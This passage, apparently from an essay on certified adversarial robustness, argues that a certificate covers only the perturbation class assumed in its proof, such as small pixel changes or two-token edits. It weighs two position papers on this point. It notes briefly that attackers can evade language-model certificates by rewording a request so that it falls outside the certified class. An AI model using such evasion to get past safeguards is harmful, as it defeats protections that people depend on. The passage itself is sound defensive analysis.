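A certificate covers only the follower class assumed in its proof. A proof about pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover a rotated image, and a proof about two changed tokens doesn't cover a rewritten prompt. A certificate can therefore be mathematically correct and still have model error. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may read more into "guaranteed" robustness than the proof supports, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certificates.

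*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for small changes as a minimal requirement in security-critical uses and argues that they end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a stronger attack. Both points are sound for the class of changes a certificate covers. A classifier that fails under invisible pixel changes is not secure, and no future attack within the class can overturn a valid proof. But attackers can switch to changes outside the class. This is easy with language models, since rewording a request usually changes far more than two tokens.
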